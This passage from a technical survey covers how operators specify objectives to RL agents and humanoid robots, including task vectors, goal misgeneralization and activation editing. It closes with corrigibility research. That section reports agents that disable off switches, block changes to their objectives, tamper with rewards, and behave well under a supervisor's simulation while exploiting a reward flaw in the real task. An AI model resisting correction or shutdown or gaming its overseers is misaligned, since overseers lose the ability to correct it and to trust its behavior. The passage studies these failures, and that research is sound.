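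Training on varied physics can make a policy less precise. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for a simulated G1 across a range of wind and gravity. That policy's error in copying motions was 13 percent higher than that of a policy trained without this variation. Adding a network that estimates the current conditions from recent movement reduced the difference to 4 percent.

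The software computes z from a random sample of stored states, so the same reward gives a slightly different vector each time. In Li and colleagues' tests, results were fairly consistent for walking at 0.3 metres per second, but a few runs scored surprisingly poorly on the very simple task of standing still. They suspect that varied physics made the stored data noisier, so an unlucky sample could produce a bad vector.

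They also tested 175 motions and 10 poses from another collection of recordings. The average error for the new motions was about the same as for the training motions, and for the new poses it was 33 percent higher. The two collections differ in difficulty, so these comparisons are rough. The new motions also came from people, so the test doesn't cover movements unlike anything a person does.

Li and colleagues say that the range and quality of the robot's behavior depend on the motions used in training. In one experiment they replaced the original recordings with a larger collection, and performance on tasks specified by rewards fell. When they asked the real robot for a pose it couldn't physically hold, it settled into a natural pose close to the target. This is sensible, but the operator has to notice that the robot isn't in the requested pose.

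### What the hardware demonstrations show

Most of the evidence from the real G1 consists of demonstrations on selected tasks. The robot danced, walked in various styles, moved between poses and got up after someone pulled it to the ground. When prompted with rewards, it sat, crouched, raised its arms and walked with its hips low. Li and colleagues describe these trials as a qualitative check and don't give success rates.

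Li and colleagues measured tracking error for six stretches of motion, using a distance that combines all 29 joints. The error averaged 1.14 radians on the robot and 0.80 in simulation with varied physics. They put the gap at only about 0.012 radians per joint, but they get this by dividing the difference by 29. A root-mean-square average gives an error of about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 9 in simulation. Part of the gap may come from the real robot's random starting pose.

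### Adding rewards and blending vectors

An operator can combine requests by adding their rewards. Since z is an average of B(s) times the reward, the vector for r₁ + r₂ is z₁ + z₂, and doubling one reward doubles its contribution. Li and colleagues combined separate rewards for the legs and arms to make the G1 walk backward with its arms raised.

The researchers also blended task vectors directly. The policy's task vectors all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, and the software can move along the shortest arc from one to another. A vector halfway between those for two skills produced a recognizable intermediate movement, both in simulation and on the robot.

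The halfway vector points in the same direction as the sum of the two original vectors, so it amounts to another combined reward. It doesn't always produce behavior in between. For example, adding the vectors for two goals can send an agent to the nearer goal instead of to a point between them.

An incomplete reward can also have several good solutions. When Li and colleagues asked the G1 to raise its arms, vectors from different samples of states produced visibly different movements. This is useful for someone who wants variety, but an operator who needs a particular movement has to specify it in more detail or choose among the results.

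### Balancing with a 4-kilogram load

If the first vector works badly, the software can search for a better one without changing the network. Li and colleagues attached a 4-kilogram weight to the G1's torso and prompted it to balance on one leg. With the vector computed directly from the pose, the robot became unstable and hit something within 5 seconds.

The search drew many vectors near the original, tried them in a simulator and moved toward the ones that scored best. The score rewarded keeping the right foot more than 15 centimetres off the ground without touching anything, and included the safety penalties. The robot balanced for over 15 seconds with the resulting vector.

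The same idea works for a whole motion. For a leap on ground with altered friction, searching over a sequence of vectors reduced tracking error by about 29 percent. In both cases, as with BLS, the policy could already produce a better response than the one the standard formula selected. But each case is a single example, and the search needs a simulator that resembles the new situation.

### What an operator has to supply

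To give the robot a new reward, an operator first needs a way to score stored states, usually a few lines of code. For crouching, the code might return 1 when the hips are about 25 centimetres above the ground and smaller numbers at other heights. The code can use only quantities in the stored states. BFM-Zero's states describe the robot's body, so its operator can't write a reward for moving a box.

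If the aim is hard to code, someone has to label the states by hand, which is impractical for 400,000 of them. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* that judging success from a single camera image can be difficult too. The training data may also be proprietary, in which case a robot's buyer might have no stored states to score.

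The sample also has to include enough examples of what the operator wants. Li and colleagues compared states from the human recordings with states from the agent's own practice. The recordings gave better vectors for walking forward, backward and sideways, while the agent's own states gave better ones for turning, crouching and moving with low hips. Two operators with identical code could therefore get different behavior if they scored different data.

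The last step is to check the result in a simulator. Because standing still occasionally fails, it may help to compute several vectors from different samples, run each one and keep one that works reliably. This can be quick. For FB-CPR's simulated figure, scoring the states took about 7 seconds, computing the vector took 3, and running the policy for 300 steps took 2. The operator would still have to test the chosen vector cautiously on the robot.

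### When the reward appears only after acting

Sometimes nobody can score stored states in advance. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) gives the examples of rewards that come directly from a user or depend on electricity prices. The agent then has to work out the task vector while acting, from the rewards it observes.

Rupf and colleagues' method, OpTI-BFM, keeps an estimate ẑ of the right vector and updates it by least squares after every reward. It also keeps a matrix V that records which features the agent has already encountered. At each step, it looks for the task vector z with the highest value of

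ψ(s, z)·ẑ + β√(ψ(s, z)ᵀV⁻¹ψ(s, z))

where ψ(s, z) is the list of successor features for the policy that follows z. The first term is the return predicted by the current estimate. The second is a bonus for behavior that would lead to unfamiliar features, and β sets its size.

Suppose the agent in the three-state world doesn't know that the reward is in s2, and each episode starts in s0. If it tries s1 first, it receives nothing, so its estimate for s1 stays at zero, but the bonus for s1 shrinks. The bonus for s2 is still large, so the agent goes there in a later episode and finds the reward.

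In tests on a simulated walker, cheetah and quadruped, OpTI-BFM took five episodes to match a vector computed from 50,000 labeled states. A version that gave less weight to old observations could also follow a target speed that changed during the run, but it could settle on poor behavior if it reduced their weight too quickly. An operator with a few labeled states can use them to give the search a better start.

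Five episodes still require about 5,000 rewards, one per step, which is too many for a person to supply individually. As with ReLA and LoLA, the agent also has to make some poor attempts first, which is risky with a heavy robot. Neither group tested its method on hardware.

Bagot and colleagues derived a very similar rule and tested it in a grid of 81 squares. The agent found the best policy after 100 to 150 noisy rewards, which is more than one per square. They note that the method fails if the features don't express the reward or if the policy never learned the right behavior. Online inference therefore replaces the stored labels without extending what the agent can do.

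### Stairs, boxes and doors

BFM-Zero has no camera and no information about objects. Several successors in late 2026 addressed these limits. *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the policy a depth camera but kept terrain information out of B. A reward for walking therefore produces the same vector on flat ground and on stairs, and the policy controls where the robot puts its feet. In simulation, a robot given one vector from a flat-ground reward adjusted its steps to stairs, slopes and separate blocks.

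The vector didn't control direction and speed precisely enough, so the robot could drift off course or step in place before an obstacle. Wang and colleagues added ordinary inputs for heading and speed. In simulated tests on new motions, the heading input reduced the average heading error from 14.6 to 6.7 degrees, and the speed input reduced the speed error from 0.32 to 0.21 metres per second. An operator who needs an exact speed may be better off entering it as a number than specifying it through a reward.

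*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a box and its contact with the hands in the state, so rewards can refer to them. Each task needs several rewards. Carrying, for example, has separate rewards for grasping, transporting and putting down the box, and the software switches between their vectors according to distance, contact and progress. The simulated robot succeeded in 94 percent of carrying trials, 75 percent of pushing trials and 70 percent of kicking trials. When the researchers knocked the robot over halfway through carrying, it succeeded in 89 percent of trials, compared with 1 percent for a method that plans the robot's movements.

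Both groups also ran their policies on a real G1, but showed examples without measuring success rates. The G1 in I-BFM handled a 0.7-kilogram box in a room with motion capture. *Movens-Zero* (2026), which covers another humanoid motion model, states that its 30 hardware runs illustrate the range of behavior and don't estimate a success rate.

*Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) gets new behavior from BFM-Zero's existing policy by changing its task vector, z, during the task. The software proposes a useful change in the joint commands, such as one that moves a hand toward a handle, and calculates which small change in z would roughly produce it. It tries many candidates in a simulator, runs the best one briefly and then searches again.

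With this method, the simulated robot climbed over a hurdle, lifted a shutter and walked under it, and opened a door while holding a cube, although BFM-Zero had not been trained with objects. The robot never lifted the shutter with even the best search over task vectors alone, and it crawled through on its torso with the best search over joint commands. The operator has to define a series of measurable steps for each task, and the search needs exact information about positions and contacts from the simulator.

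## When the agent pursues a goal other than the one supplied

Most of the failures so far were failures of skill, in which a robot fell over or could not stack its cubes. An agent can also skillfully pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent in an unfamiliar situation keeps the abilities it learned in training but uses them for something other than what its reward specified.

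An agent can learn an unintended goal even when the reward function is correct. This happens when both goals would earn about the same reward in training, so training does little to favor the intended one.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. They then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

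The agent's score partly hides this, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. For *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1 percent of them, compared with 55.5 percent for a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. The researchers think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

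The goals "go right" and "go to the wall" also coincided in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic, which estimates returns during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals, so an operator could not have used the critic's values to find out what the policy was pursuing.

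### Following the wrong guide

The researchers set up the coincidence in CoinRun on purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found a similar fault in an agent that other researchers had built to learn from a partner. The agent must visit colored spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and receives its past rewards as an input. In training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

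Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a partner that always used a wrong order. The agent followed this partner just as capably and lost more and more reward, even though its inputs included the losses. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. They count this as incompetence rather than goal misgeneralization, because their definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent still has the abilities needed for the intended goal and that its behavior fits some other goal.

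Langosco and colleagues propose a way to estimate whether an agent is pursuing a goal or following a fixed set of reactions to whatever lies ahead. They compare how probable the agent's path would be in each case. Using paths they constructed in a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99 percent probability of goal pursuit for paths to the wrong place and 7 percent for incompetent paths. The method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

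### Which of two goals the agent learns

When two features always occur together in training, it is hard to predict which one the agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so it mostly followed color. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result and traced it to the image color channel the agent had learned to use to detect its goal.

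Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 90 percent of the others.

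Most of these agents had trained on one object and then on another. Features of the first object still attracted them after the second stage, even when the second object lacked those features. Retraining an agent on a new goal, the usual alternative to an objective input, therefore doesn't reliably remove the old goal.

### How an objective input can acquire the wrong meaning

The CoinRun agent could succeed in training by always going to the same place. A goal-conditioned agent can't, because its goal changes from episode to episode, but it can still learn the wrong goal if each input always coincides with some other feature of the environment. Suppose a warehouse robot trains with the inputs "red bin" and "blue bin", and the red bin is always on the left. The robot may learn that "red bin" means "go left". It would get a perfect score in training but go to the wrong bin if someone swapped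 the two.

Preference weights could go wrong in a similar way. If walking slowly saves energy on every training floor, the agent may learn to respond to a high weight on saving energy by walking slowly, even on a slope where walking slowly uses more energy.

An agent may also ignore the input when its surroundings already indicate the task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that written instructions have little effect on robots in such cases. This resembles how the goal-conditioned policies attended less to distant goals. Ignoring the input is a different fault from misreading it, and is easier to detect.

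Few researchers have directly tested whether an objective input has become tied to the wrong thing. Dorn, Alex and Krueger come closest in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, which uses a simple environment where an explicit input can specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no reason the researchers could identify. The Snake agent collected fewer corpses when its operator gave them more weight, but its developers suspected a flaw in the reward, so it may not be another example.

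There is better evidence on how such a fault could arise inside a network. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that learns a list of numbers ψ(s) for every state. They prove, under an assumption about how training aligns these lists, that the agent in effect maximizes the discounted sum of

ψ(s)·ψ(g)

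where g is the goal. It therefore heads for states whose lists resemble the goal's list, whether or not they are near the goal. When the researchers moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal partway through training, it went to the nearest region with a similar list, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal.

The researchers also gave a patch of floor in another room the same list as the goal. The agent visited the patch much more often, and frequently detoured through it on its way to the real goal. This agent trained on a single goal, and the researchers created the false match by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often such matches arise on their own. But forward-backward agents also receive a goal as a learned list, z = B(goal). If B gives two states the same list, an operator can't ask for one without asking for the other.

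### Redirecting an agent that has no objective input

Some researchers have tried to change an agent's goal by editing the numbers inside its network while it runs. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) worked with one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which sees a picture of a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the top right. The researchers could use three distances to predict which it would do with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent for always guessing the cheese.

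About halfway through the network, the activations (the intermediate numbers it computes from the picture) form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels with high values at the position of the cheese. They then chose a target square and set the corresponding number in one of these, channel 55, to 5.5. This changed one of 32,768 activations and none of the weights, and the agent often went toward the target.

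To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability of each correct step along the shortest path to the target. For a path of n steps, the score is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

which is an average probability per step. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are not success rates. On a ten-step path where every step had these probabilities, the agent would complete the path without a wrong step only about 1 or 3 percent of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

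Control weakened as mazes got larger and as the target got farther from the agent's usual route to the top right. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

Another kind of edit worked in only one direction. The researchers computed a vector from the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent when they added it, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

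### Editing plans and routes

Later work edited an agent's route instead of its destination. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to read a Sokoban agent's plan from its activations. For each square, the classifiers predict the direction from which the agent will enter it, or the direction in which the agent will push a box off it.

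Each possible answer corresponds to a vector, and adding that vector to the activations for a square can change the plan. The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, then used these vectors to mark the short route as "never" and point the agent toward the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of trials when the edit targeted its own path, and in 56 to 81 percent when it targeted a box's path. With random vectors of similar size, the agent did so in 28 to 34 percent and 4 to 32 percent of trials, respectively.

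Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found individual channels that hold such plans in a similar agent. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86 percent of cases, while editing those for its own movements did so in 53 percent. Multiplying some of the weights by 1.4 also enabled the agent to solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. In all these experiments the agent was still trying to get boxes onto targets.

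Edits can fail even when the choice is simple. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained an agent to reach a goal by either an upper or a lower route, and it took the upper one 43 percent of the time. A common editing method, which adds the difference between the average activations on the two routes, changed that only to 41 percent. The method failed because the agent sees the same thing at the fork whichever way it will go, so its activations there are identical and their difference is zero. The activations differ only on later squares, after the agent has chosen.

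Their alternative uses the actions themselves. It scores some recorded runs by the new objective and calculates

v = average of (G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

where G is the return that followed action a, b is a typical return, and the last factor is the change in the activations h that would make the action more likely after observation o. Adding a multiple of v to the activations raised use of the upper route to 82 percent, close to the 86 percent they got by retraining. The operator can remove v at any time, but needs scored runs and a new calculation for every new objective.

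Two methods for robots need even more preparation. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a separate controller for each task to adjust the robot's activations. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains an extra steering policy and keeps the original policy fixed.

### What training with an input adds

Training corrects an agent's misreadings of an objective input when they reduce its reward, but it does not correct the agent's responses to edited activations. Mini and colleagues were surprised that their edits worked at all, because the network had never trained with altered activations. An operator also knows where an objective input is and what its values should mean, but to edit activations, someone has to search each new network for ones worth editing and then tune the size of the change.

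No study here compares the two approaches on the same task with otherwise identical agents. The closest evidence is that moving the real cheese in the picture gave better control than the edits did. The cheese works much like a goal input, since the agent trained with it in different positions. Editing is still useful when an agent has no suitable input and retraining is impractical.

### Testing the goal and its companions separately

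An operator can detect when an agent misreads its input by changing the goal independently of the features that usually accompany it. The table shows where three versions of the warehouse robot would go. The third ignores its input and always goes left.

| Input | Position of red bin | Robot that follows color | Robot that follows side | Robot that ignores the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Left, as in training | Red | Red | Red |
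| Blue | Left, as in training | Blue | Blue | Red |
| Red | Right | Red | Blue | Blue |
| Blue | Right | Blue | Red | Blue |

Changing only the input, as in the first two rows, reveals the problem with the third robot but not the second. A rank correlation between input and behavior would also miss the second robot's problem if all the test scenes resembled the training scenes. The last two rows are needed to tell whether a robot is responding to color or to side.

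*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) used this design on a real robot arm that follows written instructions. In training, a banana always appeared with one camera position and background, and a watermelon with another. In the test, both fruits lay on the table, and the researchers asked for each one in the other's training setting, with ten trials per condition.

Scoring the agent on the suspected wrong goal also helps. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores its agents on both the intended goal and the likely substitute, and checks their performance in levels where the two coincide. A low score on the intended goal with a high score on the substitute suggests a wrong goal, while low scores on everything suggest incompetence. As CoinRun showed, the evaluator also needs to know how often an agent that ignored the goal would reach it by accident.

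These tests can only separate features that someone has thought to vary. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent wasn't pursuing it, but the researchers needed the passable wall to learn that the agent was heading right rather than towards the wall.

An operator who discovers that the agent treats "red bin" as "left" could work around the problem by asking for blue whenever the bins are swapped, but removing it requires new training in which the red bin is not always on the left. This may not take many examples. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues instead enlarged the corner region that held the cheese, and the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

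## Whether an agent has reason to resist a change of objective

The agents described so far had no way to interfere when operators changed their objectives. A robot dog, for example, can't reach the computer that holds its preference weights. An agent with more options might be able to stop such a change, and under some designs stopping it would raise the score the agent maximizes. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents by default have an incentive to resist.

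### One change and three ways to plan for it

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step under its current objective, the discount factor is 0.9, and the operator will change the objective after one step. The agent can use that first step to block the change, but then it earns 0 on that step. If it doesn't block the change, it will earn 0 under the old objective on every later step.

Whether an agent has reason to block a change of objective depends on how it values its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines three agent designs. The paper is about agents that rewrite their own objectives, but the same calculations apply when an operator rewrites them.

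- A *realistic* agent foresees the change and judges the future by its current objective. Allowing the change is worth 1. Blocking is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so it blocks.
- An *ignorant* agent plans as if its current objective were permanent. It expects 10 if it carries on and 9 if it wastes a step on blocking, so it doesn't block.
- A *hedonistic* agent judges each step by whichever objective holds at that step, so its choice depends on how much the new objective pays.

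| Design | Value of allowing | Value of blocking | Blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| Ignorant | 10 | 9 | No |
| Hedonistic, new objective pays 1 per step | 10 | 9 | No |
| Hedonistic, new objective pays 2 | 19 | 9 | No |
| Hedonistic, new objective pays 0.5 | 5.5 | 9 | Yes |

Even if the operator planned no change, the hedonistic agent would give up one step's reward to switch to the objective that gives 2 per step, because its total reward would be 18 instead of 10.

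The realistic agent would resist a large change to its objective but not a small one. If its later behavior still earned a fraction x per step by the old objective, allowing the change would be worth 1 + 9x, so the agent would block it only if x were below 8/9.

A hedonistic chess program that found a way to edit its objective would make every position count as a win and then have no reason to play well. A realistic program would leave its objective alone, because changing it would make its future self win fewer games. For the same reason, it would resist a designer who wanted to correct a mistake in the objective. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to changing itself as to staying the same, so it may damage itself by accident.

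### Rocks, diamonds and a user in the way

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works out the best strategy for each design in one small grid world. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. A user on the direct route corrects the mistake when the agent passes. Two other squares let the agent flip the signs of the two rewards itself.

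The hedonistic design is a standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximizes whatever reward it receives. It does best by setting both numbers to +1 and collecting everything. A realistic agent walks around the user and collects rocks. An ignorant agent has no reason to avoid the user or to visit the other squares, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

The paper calls the realistic agent "TI-considering" and the ignorant one "TI-ignoring". TI stands for time inconsistency, as when an agent delivers rocks and then removes them under a new reward to make room for diamonds.

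Everitt and colleagues prove that a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if rewards depend only on the state of the world and the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption could easily fail. If a warehouse robot had a lamp that showed its current setting, and people stepped aside when the lamp showed "urgent", the robot could reach its present goal faster by switching to "urgent".

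The drawback of this design is that the agent won't protect its objective from accidents or intruders either. Designers have to decide whether that protection matters more than the user's ability to change the objective.

Another approach is to make the agent unsure of its objective, so that it treats what the user tells it as evidence, but this can also go wrong. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that if it asks which is right, someone will tell it cakes. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1 point. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, each worth half a point because it is only half convinced that it should kill. That totals 1.5 points, so the agent doesn't ask. If cakes had been the easier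 option, it would have been eager to ask.

Armstrong's remedy is to require that, whatever facts the agent knows, none of its actions can change, on average, the probability it assigns to any objective. It isn't clear how to build such an agent.

### Learning to ignore interruptions

Operators sometimes need to override an agent briefly without changing its objective. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, and the robot may learn to stay indoors even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

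They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. This is the ignorant design applied to learning, and some algorithms, such as Q-learning, already have this property. When Q-learning updates the value of an action, it adds the discounted value of the best next action to the reward. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if an operator forced it.

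Suppose an agent can earn 0.9 per step in one place or 1 per step in another, but in the second place an operator often interrupts it by forcing it to take an action that earns 0. Q-learning estimates what each place would be worth without interruptions, which is 1.8 and 2 with a discount factor of 0.5, so it learns to choose the second. If interruptions happen at least half the time, Sarsa's estimate for the second place is less than 1.75, so it learns to avoid that place. Orseau and Armstrong prevent this by having Sarsa update with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

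The protection works only if the interruption replaces the agent's action. If a button instead changes how the environment responds to the action, Q-learning counts the lost reward like any other loss. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent trained with a stop button learned to take a detour to disable the button and then return to its rewards.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four algorithms in two small grid worlds adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but afterwards many of its actions are random.

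| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updating with its own policy's action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updating with the action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved correctly in both environments. Those that ignored interruptions also ignored damage to themselves, because in both environments the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose.

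In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's behavior before letting it do a real task, and the reward function had a flaw that the agent could exploit. In all 100 training runs with evolution strategies, which select policies only by their total reward, the agent behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Agents trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught them.

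Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. They also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions. If an operator stops a robot at two o'clock every night, the robot should put down its load beforehand, but an agent that ignores interruptions would not.

### Paying the agent to accept a change

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed using a compensating reward to cancel an agent's incentive to resist a change of objective. The first version concerned an AI that its operators could blow up. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would gain nothing by seizing the detonator.

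Armstrong's 2015 paper extends this to changes of objective. When an agent switches from objective u to objective v, its score becomes

v − E(v | the change goes through) + E(u | the change fails)

The second term subtracts the reward the agent expects under the new objective, and the third adds the reward it would have received under the old one. In the first example, suppose the new objective gives a reward of 2 per step. At the moment of the change, the agent expects 20 from the new objective and would have expected 10 from the old one, so the compensation is −10. Allowing the change is worth 1 + 0.9 × (20 − 10) = 10, and it would still be worth 10 if the new objective gave 0.5 per step. Blocking is worth 9. The agent therefore follows the old objective until the change and the new one afterwards, and has no reason to prevent or hasten the change.

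But an indifferent agent also has no reason to preserve the mechanism that makes the change possible. It might dismantle the operator's button for parts, or build other agents that have no button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists it as a separate requirement that the agent want to preserve the switch, in addition to neither preventing nor causing its use. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, point out that the agent would also neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensation, and suggest altering the formula slightly to make it more stable.

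How the reward for shutting down is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that bases this reward on the value the agent would expect once it had reached the button. The agent can still have a reason to take a route that avoids the button.

An indifferent agent also makes no preparations for its next objective, and would give up anything it will later value in exchange for a tiny gain now. Suppose the agent in the three-state world has the objective of being in s1, and the operator will change the objective to being in s2 after one step. The agent goes straight to s1, which it can never leave, so the change goes through but has no effect. If it had waited one step in s0, it could have followed the new objective. An ignorant agent makes the same mistake.

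Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had yet met all of their requirements, even for the simpler problem of a shutdown button.

### Which design the trained policies resemble

Most policies with an objective input probably resemble the ignorant design, though this is inferred from how the training software calculates returns, not from experiments. Goals and preference weights usually stay fixed for a whole training episode, so the agent never experiences a change that it could benefit from blocking or causing. The forward-backward method makes the same assumption, since F(s, a, z) predicts the visits of a policy that follows z forever. Most training environments also contain no action that affects the objective input.

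Changing the objective in the middle of training episodes could give the agent an incentive to influence those changes, if its actions can affect them. The kind of incentive would depend on how the software adds up the rewards. If it scores each step by the objective in force at that step, it trains a hedonistic agent. For example, if an automatic supervisor puts more weight on stability whenever a robot stumbles, and points for stability are easier to earn than points for speed, the robot could learn to stumble on purpose.

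MOPPO, the method used to train the Tetris agent, might instead produce a realistic agent, because it applies the current weights to its estimates of future returns. If the weights changed during training episodes, those estimates would include what the agent did under the later weights, but MOPPO would score it using the earlier ones. An agent trained this way would gain by blocking a change if it could.

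Designers could avoid both problems by making the changes at random, so that nothing the agent does affects them. An agent scored by whichever setting is current would then have a reason to stay ready for a new objective, for instance by avoiding states it can't leave.

The available experiments test this reasoning only indirectly. The Tetris agent responded to new weights mid-run, but it could not refuse them. Langlois and Everitt's agents could disable an off switch, but the switch stopped their movements rather than changing their objective. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a simulated agent that builds cars could take an action that changed its reward function. It avoided the action whenever the new function would have made it behave differently, and was otherwise indifferent. This matches the calculation for a realistic agent, but the agent was designed to plan that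 way, so the result doesn't show which design ordinary training produces.

Researchers could test this more directly by taking a policy with an objective input and adding a lever that locks the input at its current setting. They could train one copy with a setting that stays fixed throughout each episode and another with a setting that changes during the episode, then compare how often each copy pulls the lever.

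## Goals, scores and rewards compared with written instructions

Many current robots follow written instructions, so an operator may not need to supply a goal state, target score, weights or reward. Suppose a robot is about to carry a box of glasses to a table, and its operator wants to tell it to "carry this gently and do not hurry". The operator can convey much more of this request with some of these inputs than with others.

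A goal state can specify that the box ends up upright on the table, but it can't express either half of the request, because both are about what happens on the way there.

A target return can make the agent carry the box gently only if the designers' reward already measured gentleness. In that case, a user can set a high target to request the gentlest carrying the agent has learned. With a moderate target, the agent could jolt the box a little or take too long, since both might earn the same score.

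Preference weights suit the request well if the designers included separate rewards for smooth movement and for speed. The operator can then shift weight from speed to smoothness, much as the robot dog's operator can favor stability. But a weight of 0.7 doesn't correspond to any particular speed, so the operator has to find a good setting by trial and error.

With a task vector, the operator can specify limits precisely by writing a reward that drops whenever the box moves faster than 0.3 metres per second or accelerates sharply. This works only if the stored states describe the box, which BFM-Zero's do not, and if the learned features can express the limits.

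An operator can make the whole request in one sentence without defining "gently". The robot's response depends on which movements its training data paired with such words, so the operator can't tell in advance how gentle it will be.

| Input | What the operator can ask for | What the operator needs | How to check a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state | Any end state the agent can represent | Measurements or a picture | Measure the distance from the goal |
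| Target return | More or less of one fixed reward | The usual range of scores | Compare the achieved and requested scores |
| Preference weights | A balance between listed rewards | A few numbers and some trial runs | Compare it with runs at other weights |
| Task vector | Any reward the features can express | Code and stored states, or labels | Compute the reward, though the best possible total may be unknown |
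| Text | Whatever training connected with words | A sentence | Ask a person or another model to judge |

Speed of change matters less in this comparison, because a new goal, score or set of weights takes effect at the agent's next step and written instructions are nearly as fast. The main delays come from translating one kind of input into another.

### Sentences, pictures and labels in one robot

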